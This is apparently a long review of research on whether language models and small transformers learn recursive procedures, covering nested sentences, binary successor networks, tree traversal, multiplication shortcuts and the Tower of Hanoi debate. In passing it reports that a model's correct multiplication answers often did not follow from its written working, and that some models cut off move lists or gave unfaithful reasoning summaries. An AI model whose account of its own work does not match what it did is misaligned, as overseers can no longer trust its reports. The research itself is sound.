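The gap is less consistent on other questions. It first appeared at three clauses and reached about 9 points at six, across all question types and the three models tested without thinking (Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Claude's average gap over every combination of level and question type is about 8 points, far below the median of 26.8 points that Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise, so some large gaps must run in the opposite direction.

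On questions that asked for the consequence of someone's involvement, the models did score higher with implausible sentences (20%) than with plausible ones (15%). Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers. The wording of the questions may also explain some of the errors. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer about the dog is "none", but a reasonable reader might say that it barked.

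The two halves differ in their words as well as in how nouns and verbs are paired. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while a program assembled the implausible ones from a list of distinctive verbs, some of them awkward, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Part of the gap could come from this unusual wording. Sentences in which any noun could go with any verb, like Hardt's, would help separate the effect of wording from the effect of pairing.

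The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that meaning interfered. Gemini rejected the correct verb, "orbited", and chose "cycled around" because it made more sense for a bicycle. In another sentence, a teacher read a mailman his rights, but Gemini answered that "no one in this sentence directly reads rights to the mailman". DeepSeek's reasoning model got the same question right after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, while Claude took 601 tokens. Extra reasoning sometimes led to errors on simple tasks. Claude and DeepSeek both counted the four characters in one sentence correctly, then kept reasoning and switched to a wrong answer.

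Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people and concluded that meaning affects people less predictably than it affects models. This comparison is weak evidence because each human score comes from only three people, each answering six questions about one sentence. On plausible sentences, accuracy fell to 39% with three clauses and rose to 72% with four. That is a difference of six answers, and it may only mean that one sentence was easier than the other.

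Tests with artificial languages give a similar result for models. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could follow a grammar supplied in the prompt, with instructions nested ten levels deep. Their performance dropped sharply when meaningless symbols replaced the familiar keywords, although the structure stayed the same.

### Explaining the structure

Researchers can also ask a model to analyse a nested sentence. In *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion*, Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) asked GPT-4 to find recursive structures in sentences and add more levels. It extended one sentence to include "a girl that a dog that a cat chased followed", which is correctly nested. It had more trouble drawing the structure of "Martha's neighbor's sister's dog's tail". Its first diagram put all the owners on one level, and it reached the right nesting only after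 the researchers asked twice whether its diagram was correct.

In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) later extended this work to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Three linguistics students graded its diagrams of 30 new recursive sentences, some of them centre-embedded. They judged 87% correct, compared with about 36% for each of three older models. The older models did better at adding another level to a sentence than at drawing its structure.

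Such answers show that a model can apply a linguist's method to a new sentence, but not that it uses the same structure when it reads normally. People can also have one ability without the other; a fluent speaker may be unable to draw a syntax tree. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that models often explain grammar less well than meaning. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists two open questions: how closely a model's explanations match the grammar it uses, and how much they come from linguistics texts in its training data.

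### People fail too

People read nested sentences slowly and can also miss errors in them. Hardt describes a 1999 study by Gibson and Thomas in which people found "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" as acceptable as the complete sentence, which has "admitted" before "met". Without "admitted", the sentence has three subjects but only two verbs.

GPT-4 also struggled to detect missing verbs. After ten examples, it could tell complete sentences from incomplete ones 84% of the time when they had two embedded clauses, but only 59% of the time when they had four. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-4 did no better than that with five examples or none. Counting the nouns and verbs would have given the right answer every time, so GPT-4 can't have been counting reliably.

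Linguists credit people with a recursive grammar despite their errors on nested sentences, which they attribute to limited memory. If failing on three nested clauses doesn't rule out recursion in people, it doesn't rule it out in a model either. Lampinen warns against comparing models with an imagined perfect speaker when real people make more errors.

Models and people may make errors for different reasons, though. A transformer can look back at every earlier word in the sentence, and Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, attributes models' advantage over people on nested agreement to this larger memory. A model that fails on a short sentence therefore still has access to every word. Some failures may instead occur because the model has too few steps to work out the answer. On easy questions about implausible sentences with six clauses, Claude's accuracy rose from 43%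 to 92% when it could write out its reasoning first.

Reliance on meaning doesn't clearly separate models from people either. Amouyal and colleagues also tested sentences such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Taken literally, this means people can ignore any head injury, but most readers understand the more sensible opposite. People gave the literal answer 28% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 83% of the time.

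## What do networks learn in place of the recursive rule?

A network that doesn't use the recursive procedure may still use a method simple enough for researchers to write down. They can then work out which inputs the method gets wrong and check whether the network fails on the same ones. The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add one to binary numbers. Its method works for almost every number but can't handle numbers made up entirely of 1s.

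### Adding one in binary

Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, so 1011 means 8 + 2 + 1, or 11. The *successor* of a number is that number plus one. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, chose this function because it has a short recursive definition:

- The successor of 1 is 10.
- If a number ends in 0, change that 0 to 1.
- If a longer number ends in 1, change that 1 to 0 and replace the digits before it with their successor.

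The successor of the binary number 1011 is the successor of 101 followed by a 0. The successor of 101 is, in turn, the successor of 10 followed by a 0. The successor of 10 is 11, so the answer is 1100, or 12 in decimal. The more 1s a number ends with, the deeper the recursion.

The researchers trained transformers with two layers for reading the input and two for writing the output. The largest training set paired each number from 1 to 131,072 with its successor, without showing the steps in between. Some networks worked with digits in the usual order and others with digits in reverse.

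With the usual order, the network learned to find the last 0 in the input, copy everything before it, write a 1 in its place and fill the rest with 0s:

| Input | Copy | Write | Fill with | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 00 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 10110 | 1011 | 1 | nothing | 10111 | 10111 |
| 100111 | 10 | 1 | 000 | 101000 | 101000 |
| 111 | no 0 to find | – | – | usually 100 | 1000 |

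This method handles the whole run of 1s at once, whatever its length, and never finds the successor of a smaller number.

The last row shows where it breaks down. The input 111 has no 0 to replace, so the answer needs one more digit than the input. The network failed on every test input of this kind. In 91% of its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, which would turn 7 into 4 instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network still finds the position just before the run of 1s, which is now in the blank padding in front of the number. The network writes the leading 1 there, adds 0s and stops too early.

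Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 are all 1s in binary, so the method is right for 99.99% of them. A test on 1,000 random 17-digit binary numbers would have about a 98% chance of missing the problem. The failures stood out in this study because the researchers measured accuracy separately at each recursion depth.

### Changing the answer while the network writes it

The first clue to the method came from an attention head in the last layer, which the researchers called a *recursion head*. Once the answer changed from 1s to 0s, this head kept attending to the last digit before the change. It seems to track where the 0s begin, and despite its name, it doesn't repeat a procedure on a smaller number.

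Attention patterns show where a network gets information but not how the network uses it, so the researchers also intervened while the network was generating its answer. They first changed, added or removed digits it had already generated. The network could still complete the rest of the answer correctly, so it wasn't relying much on those digits.

The network relied much more on *position codes*, the numbers that mark where each token is in a transformer's input. When the researchers moved the code for the place just before the run of 1s, the network began writing a 1 and then 0s from the new place. When they moved the code for the end of the answer, the network stopped immediately. The input digits hadn't changed, so a procedure that worked through them one at a time should not have switched at these points.

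Reversing the digits was enough to make networks learn a different method for the same function. In reverse, 1011 becomes 1101 and its successor becomes 0011, so the network must write 0s until it reaches the place for the new 1, then copy the rest. A 1 in its own output triggered the copying. When the researchers changed one of its 0s to a 1, it switched to copying and got all the remaining digits right in 93% of cases.

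The *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, also mattered. With a much lower rate, no recursion head formed, and the network followed the reconstructed method less reliably on long numbers. When trained on examples with at most three levels of recursion, it also did worse on deeper inputs, despite nearly perfect training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it had learned a different algorithm. Their follow-up paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), more cautiously described the difference as one of precision in carrying out the algorithm. The evidence fits either reading, since the researchers didn't reconstruct the method the network used at the lower rate.

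### How much did the reconstruction predict?

This approach offers its strongest evidence when it predicts failures. Many methods could explain why a network gets most numbers right, but few imply that it will fail on exactly the numbers with no 0. If the network had memorised its training examples, it should have struggled with new numbers in general. If it could handle only a certain depth of recursion, it should have treated 11111 and 101111 alike, because both need four recursive steps. The reconstructed method fails on 11111 but gives the right answer for 101111.

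The missing 0 can't explain all the errors, because the 2024 follow-up lists a second problem case, numbers such as 101111, which do contain a 0. These numbers are about as rare in the training data as those made only of 1s, so the network may not have learned to apply its method to them reliably.

It is also unclear how much of the prediction was made before the network's wrong answers were known. Both papers describe the failures at the greatest depths before explaining them, and the explanation of the missing digit draws on those wrong answers. The method implies that numbers without a 0 will cause problems, but not, by itself, that the answer will be one digit short. A stricter test would be to record the expected wrong answer for each input before running the network.

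The method is a heuristic, since it is predictably wrong on some inputs, but one more rule would make it an exact non-recursive algorithm: if the input has no 0, the output is a 1 followed by as many 0s as the input has digits. It differs from memorisation because the same few steps produce answers for numbers the network has never seen, and from recursion because it never solves a smaller problem of the same kind.

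When Zhang and colleagues repeated the missing cases more often in the training data, accuracy on them improved greatly and accuracy on other numbers hardly changed. Making each such example change the weights more strongly worked less well because it caused errors elsewhere. The network's design therefore didn't prevent it from learning these cases. However, a network that passes after this extra training may only have added the missing rule to its shortcut. The remedy also depends on knowing which inputs to repeat, which the researchers learned only by studying the failures.

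### One step is easy to learn

A network could easily follow the recursive definition if it could carry out one step and then repeat it. In the follow-up, small transformers learned a single step almost perfectly, remaining more than 99% accurate on numbers 18 to 20 digits longer than any in training. As with He's locator and replacer, an outside program could repeat the step until it reached an answer. The original networks hadn't learned to repeat the step themselves, and their training examples never required it.

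The researchers also probed the hidden states for signs of recursion. On new inputs, the probes correctly classified whether a number needed recursion 51% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. They identified the total depth of recursion only 13% or 14% of the time. Probes for the current depth at each digit did better in the layers that produce the answer, with about 54% accuracy for the usual order and 32% to 37% for the reverse.

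Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks didn't closely follow a recursive procedure. The interventions support this more strongly than the probes do. For the first two measurements, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole number. But only the last digit determines whether a number needs recursion, so averaging may have obscured information that the network had.

### Listing the contents of a tree

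The successor function makes only one recursive call at a time. Tree traversal is harder because each branching point leads to two smaller trees. Suppose *a* is at the top of a tree, with *b* on its left and *c* on its right, and *b* has *d* and *e* below it. One way to write this tree is a(b(d)(e))(c).

A *preorder* traversal lists each point before the trees below it, which gives a, b, d, e, c. An *inorder* traversal lists the left tree, then the point, then the right tree, which gives d, b, e, a, c. The two recursive definitions are almost identical, so the tasks should be about equally difficult for a network that followed them.

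Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 trees with five or six levels and tested them on 1,000 trees of the same depths but with new shapes. The networks could do preorder traversals but failed completely at inorder ones. The written tree already lists its letters in preorder, so a network can copy them and skip the brackets. Copying the letters this way is exact at any depth and requires no recursion. The networks seem to have used this method, since their attention focused on the letters and largely ignored the brackets.

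The networks learned the full preorder traversal better than its individual recursive steps. If they had built the traversal from those steps, they should have learned the steps at least as well.

Inorder traversal has no such simple trick. The network must hold back *a* until it has listed everything in the left tree, then find it again. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this requires a stack or a more sophisticated network. Counting depth might also be enough, since a network could use depth to find the right letter, much as the two-layer bracket matcher finds an open bracket. But the trained networks showed no sign of a general counter.

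The networks did learn to carry out a fixed number of inorder steps. To see how, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a different run and measured how much the answer changed. They then examined what the most important heads attended to. When the task required two steps, the network could find the letter it needed by skipping a fixed number of brackets. With three steps there were several candidates, and the network also used brackets in its own output to choose between them. Adding more attention heads let networks handle more complex trees, which is consistent with different heads handling different depths. A network that needs a separate method for each depth will fail once the trees are deep enough.

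GPT-4 had a similar weakness when prompted with examples of the task. On trees with five levels, its first answer was always right for preorder but right only half the time for inorder. When it wrote out the inorder steps, a typical mistake was to list a node before its left subtree, as preorder requires.

### Matching fragments of a calculation

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in large language models whose internal activations they couldn't inspect. They tested the models on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a task with a natural recursive solution. The third task is to choose numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two neighbours. From 3, 2, 4, for example, the best choice is 3 and 4. An optimal choice either leaves out the first number or includes it and skips the second, and either way the same problem remains for a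 shorter list.

The researchers represented each solution as a *computation graph*, which shows every intermediate result and the values it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent results, here 63 to 6 to 34 to 343. It measures how many steps must be done in sequence, not how many brackets are nested.

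"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) proposed that models solve multi-step problems by *subgraph matching*, or piecing together fragments of calculations from their training data. The paper tested this by counting how often each intermediate result, together with everything it depended on, appeared in training. Fragments from problems the models answered correctly appeared more often than fragments from problems they got wrong.

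That fits subgraph matching but doesn't establish it, because common fragments may also be easier, for example if they involve smaller digits or fewer carries. A model with a general but unreliable method would then do better on them too. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

They had better evidence for some simpler patterns, which they predicted from the task itself. Their measure was the share of uncertainty about an output digit *Y* that disappears once some input digits *X* are known:

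(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the initial uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is what remains after seeing *X*. A value of 1 means that *X* completely determines *Y*. For example, the last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their product. Their first digits strongly predict the first digit of the product but don't determine it, since 11 × 11 is 121 and 19 × 19 is 361. The models learned both the exact pattern and the heuristic one, so they could get the first and last digits of an answer right without doing the whole calculation.

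Further training didn't produce a general method. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when they trained it to write out the steps. They continued the training long after its scores had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, and it did no better on larger problems.

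The model's correct answers also didn't always follow from its written steps. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its working contained at least one mistake 82% of the time. The model may have memorised some of these answers from its earlier training.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that small errors compound, so accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps if mistakes rarely cancel out. But a recursive procedure with occasional errors would produce the same decline, so the decline can't show which method a model uses.

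### Multiplication since 2023

The scores in *Faith and Fate* are out of date. In that paper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplications, five times each. Three newer models were right every time, even on the one with nine-digit numbers. *Sketchpad* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on products of numbers with up to 20 digits and sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits. It got 217 of 220 right, and all three errors were on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers.

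Models have also become much better at logic grid puzzles. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the best score for a language model alone on one widely used set was 91.7% as of June 2026. A small model that translated the puzzles for a conventional solver reached 97.9%.

Models still make mistakes on short problems when they have to answer at once. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on multiplying every pair of numbers in increasing order of size. Its first error was at 127 × 82, where it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. In *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), much smaller models got between 25% and 61% of problems right. When one of these models got the tens digit wrong, its answer was still correctly odd or even in that digit 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. Models from two other families didn't show this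 pattern.

Sato's results also suggest that matching familiar examples matters less in larger models. The correlation between accuracy and how often the relevant text appears on the web fell from 0.27 in the smallest of seven Qwen2.5 models to 0.04 in the largest. Sato sees this as a shift from memorisation towards an algorithm. But the largest model was right 98.6% of the time, so part of the decline may be due to how little its accuracy varied.

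The successor network's worst case is a carry that runs through every digit, as when adding 1 to binary 111. This case can be the easiest for a model that writes out its working. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models were at least 96.8% accurate on additions with a carry through every digit, but only 66% to 74% accurate when the digits looked as if they would produce a long carry but didn't. Those errors suggest that the models responded to a surface cue even while writing out an algorithm.

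How a network is trained can determine whether it learns to multiply. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. When they gave it only problems and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better. When they included the intermediate steps at first and gradually removed them, the two-layer network reached 100% without writing out any steps.

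The failed network had learned the three lowest digits and the highest one, but never the four in between. This resembles the partial successes in *Faith and Fate*, since the middle digits depend on more of the input. In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions. The second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues also found that the network could learn without written working if they trained it to predict a running total as well as the answer.

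## What does a fall in accuracy with depth show?

Language models usually become less accurate as nesting gets deeper, but this fall alone doesn't show how they solved the shallower problems. They may have used a heuristic that fails on deeper problems, a sound procedure with a small chance of error at every step, or a method that eventually needs more layers, output or memory than they have. All three can produce very similar graphs of accuracy against depth. Much of the argument about these explanations has centred on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

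### Three explanations and their curves

A heuristic that uses only a few levels of nesting is accurate down to that depth. Beyond it, accuracy drops to the rate at which the heuristic gives the right answer by luck, which is 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, and stays there however deep the nesting goes. That rate can be so high that accuracy hardly falls at all, as with the chains of AND and OR.

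A small error rate at each step makes accuracy fall smoothly with depth. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer, it completes *T* steps correctly with probability *p*^*T*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps correctly 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time.

A hard limit on depth makes accuracy drop suddenly, because the model succeeds up to the limit and always fails beyond it. If the limit comes from the number of layers, writing out intermediate steps should help. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that it did in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. On competition mathematics, the model's accuracy without written steps fell from 45.5% on the shallowest problems to 15.4% on the deepest, but with written steps it stayed between 82% and 88%. On programming tasks, where depth meant nesting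 in the code, accuracy fell from 28.6% to zero without written steps and stayed above 83% with them. A shortage of layers would explain these results, but written steps could also produce them by making each operation more reliable.

### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The textbook solution is recursive. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the nine on top of it. The same procedure moves the nine, and so on down to a single disk.

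Each extra disk adds only one level of recursion but roughly doubles the number of moves, since *n* disks need 2^*n* − 1. The last column of the table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*:

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% | 310 |
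| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | about 0% | 81,910 |

Even if a model is equally reliable on every move, its accuracy appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. An output limit of 64,000 tokens would have no effect up to 12 disks but would make 13 impossible.

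The puzzle also has an exact non-recursive solution. If the disks are numbered from the smallest and the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so disk 2 moves. The smallest disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, and any other disk has only one legal place to go. A model could therefore solve very tall towers without recursion.

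### The Apple experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens.

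The Tower of Hanoi was one of four puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Accuracy collapsed at much shorter solutions in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and River Crossing (11 moves). The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to write less, even though they had most of their allowed length left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities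 that generalise.

### Did the models run out of room?

In a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen attributed the fall in accuracy to limits on output. Some models had stopped partway through a list of moves and written that they were doing so to keep it from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. But there were only a few trials. The recursive program is also a standard textbook example, so a model can reproduce it without being able to carry out its steps.

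Lawsen estimates that a 64,000-token limit wouldn't matter until there were more than 12 disks, and acknowledges that the collapse came well before that. Lawsen suggests that models stop before reaching the limit to save space. If so, they should leave a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. But in a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

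*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether the output limit explains the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without end.

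This is good evidence against an output limit, but not against accumulated errors. Dividing the solution into stages doesn't reduce the total number of moves, so a small error rate per move would spoil just as many solutions.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) also removed the need to remember where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 made one move at a time, and a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models' performance collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time.

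Poor memory for the position can't explain this. Occasional random slips don't explain it well either, because a model could undo a legal but unhelpful move. The loops look more like the result of a fixed way of choosing moves that leads to the wrong position. But there was only one run per model at each size, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

### Impossible crossings and very long ones

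Lawsen's strongest objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat for three people, the puzzle cannot be solved for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases, but noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle has a simple repeating solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent.

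The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The result also limits how high the model's error rate on simple, repetitive moves could be. A model that got each crossing right 99% of the time would complete only 14% of these long runs.

### Failing with the algorithm in hand

Shojaee and colleagues thought it especially significant that models failed even with the algorithm in the prompt, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. But if the models already knew the algorithm and made mistakes in carrying it out, including it in the prompt wouldn't help. The result is evidence against the idea that the models failed to find the method, and it fits accumulated errors at least as well as a failure of reasoning.

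To check whether random word choices caused the errors, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always selects the most likely token. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal sampling. This is weaker evidence against random word choices as the cause than it seems, because there is only one eight-disk puzzle. At temperature zero the model gives essentially one answer to it, so a single mistake counts as a complete collapse. The setting also doesn't remove inaccuracies in the model's internal calculations.

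The positions of the first mistakes are better evidence against a constant error rate. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with 12 disks it made fewer than 50. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the top ten disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. Unless the difference was due to chance, the model was less reliable on the same moves when the tower was taller.

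The eight-disk figure supports the same conclusion. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the error rate is about one in 40 per move. At that rate a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. One possible reason is that models switched to a hastier method on larger puzzles, which would also explain why they wrote less.

Later models have the same problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, among others, on nine puzzles. It attributes the sharp collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound as each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

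### A formula for accumulated errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed the idea of small errors into a precise theory. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a transformer should attend to only a few tokens. In their theory it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones, and the resulting noise grows with the length of the task. The model outputs a wrong token once the noise crosses a threshold. For a task of length *c*, the predicted accuracy is:

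*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*^(*s*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The researchers adjust two numbers to fit each model and task. The first, *r*, measures the noise, and the second, *q*, is roughly the number of ways the output can plausibly go wrong.

When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares this curve, with *r* set to 0.0001, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

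| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

As noise accumulates with depth, accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then falls steeply. A model that uses the same method at every depth could therefore seem to reach a sudden limit.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplication, and applying a chain of linear functions. For the Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied the solution's length by asking for only the first *c* moves. They shuffled the disks' labels to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution, and supplied the binary rule.

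Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased, and it followed the predicted curve. The models didn't have to plan anything, so Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Their version tests only whether models can execute a non-recursive rule, so it shows that accuracy can collapse without recursion, but not how models would handle the recursive solution.

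### What a good fit can't rule out

The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. The clear exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt made the model follow a specific digit-by-digit algorithm, its accuracy matched the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect it had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths. A bad fit can therefore be a sign that a model is mixing methods.

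A good fit is harder to interpret. The published formula assumes that errors reinforce one another as the text gets longer. A version in which errors are independent and partly cancel out fits the data equally well on average, so a good fit isn't enough to tell even these two versions of the same theory apart.

A fall in accuracy with depth also doesn't rule out a heuristic. Suppose a heuristic succeeds unless a certain pattern occurs in the input, and each additional symbol has a 0.1% chance of completing that pattern. Its accuracy falls with length in the same way as that of a sound procedure with a random error rate of 0.1% per step. Unlike the sound procedure, the heuristic fails on the same inputs every time.

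Raju and Netrapalli found better support for their mechanism by changing the prompt. If irrelevant tokens cause errors, labelling each digit with its place should help the model attend to the right one. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, which attaches a power of *x* to every digit. It then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The theory had suggested this improvement, but the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

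### What tests from 2026 found

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (June 2026), Chapra, Kumar and colleagues fitted the curve *p*^*N* to accuracy on tasks with 5 to 50 steps. They call the number of steps "depth", but it is really length. The five models they tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old and didn't use a separate reasoning stage.

The curve fitted well when Claude had to track the values of seven variables. The best fit was 98.7% accuracy per step, which predicts 52% at 50 steps, and Claude scored 55%. The curve fitted poorly when Claude had to track numbers moving round a grid. It predicts 48% at ten steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. Accuracy levelled off, which could happen if some inputs were much easier than others.

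A third task required models to track a network of alliances and rivalries in which each new relationship could imply others. The models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Chapra and colleagues suggest that transformers lack the stack-like memory the task requires. But labelling each agent's position in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy at 15 steps from zero to 20%, so a fixed limit of the architecture can't explain all the failures.

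Training can also raise the depth at which accuracy collapses. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) introduced ScaleLogic, a set of problems in which a model must pick which of four conclusions follows from given facts and rules. They trained a small Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The training steps it needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. Doubling the depth doubled the steps needed for simple if-then rules and multiplied them by about six for the richest logic.

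Models trained on deeper proofs could also solve deeper new ones. The two models trained on the deepest proofs, with 12 and 14 levels, fell to chance accuracy at about three times their training depth. If the number of layers in the models had set the limit, training on deeper proofs shouldn't have changed the depth at which they failed.

Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models that had not had this training, using 30 ScaleLogic problems at each depth. GPT-4o's accuracy was near chance by depth 8. The four reasoning models, which included GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5, became markedly less accurate after depth 12, but one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, was still above chance at depth 32.

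The most recent results come from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026). Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The rule p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X) means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X, and s holds for X. To prove p, one proves q and s, then whatever they depend on, until only facts remain. This procedure is recursive, even though none of the benchmark's rules refers back to itself.

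Half the queries were provable, so guessing would score 50%. All eight models did well on shallow proofs, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ended near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Some smaller Qwen models ran out of output tokens before they reached an answer.

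Several models answered "unprovable" more often as depth increased, which the researchers interpret as giving up. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. Models also often gave bad reasons for correct rejections. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries at that depth, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

A sound procedure that occasionally overlooked a fact would produce the same pattern. A proof needs all its facts, so overlooking one makes a provable query look unprovable. The model would still answer an unprovable query correctly, even if it were wrong about which fact was missing. The number of facts also grows quickly with depth, like the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Between depths 4 and 10, the typical input roughly doubled in size with every two levels, and all of it was part of the proof.

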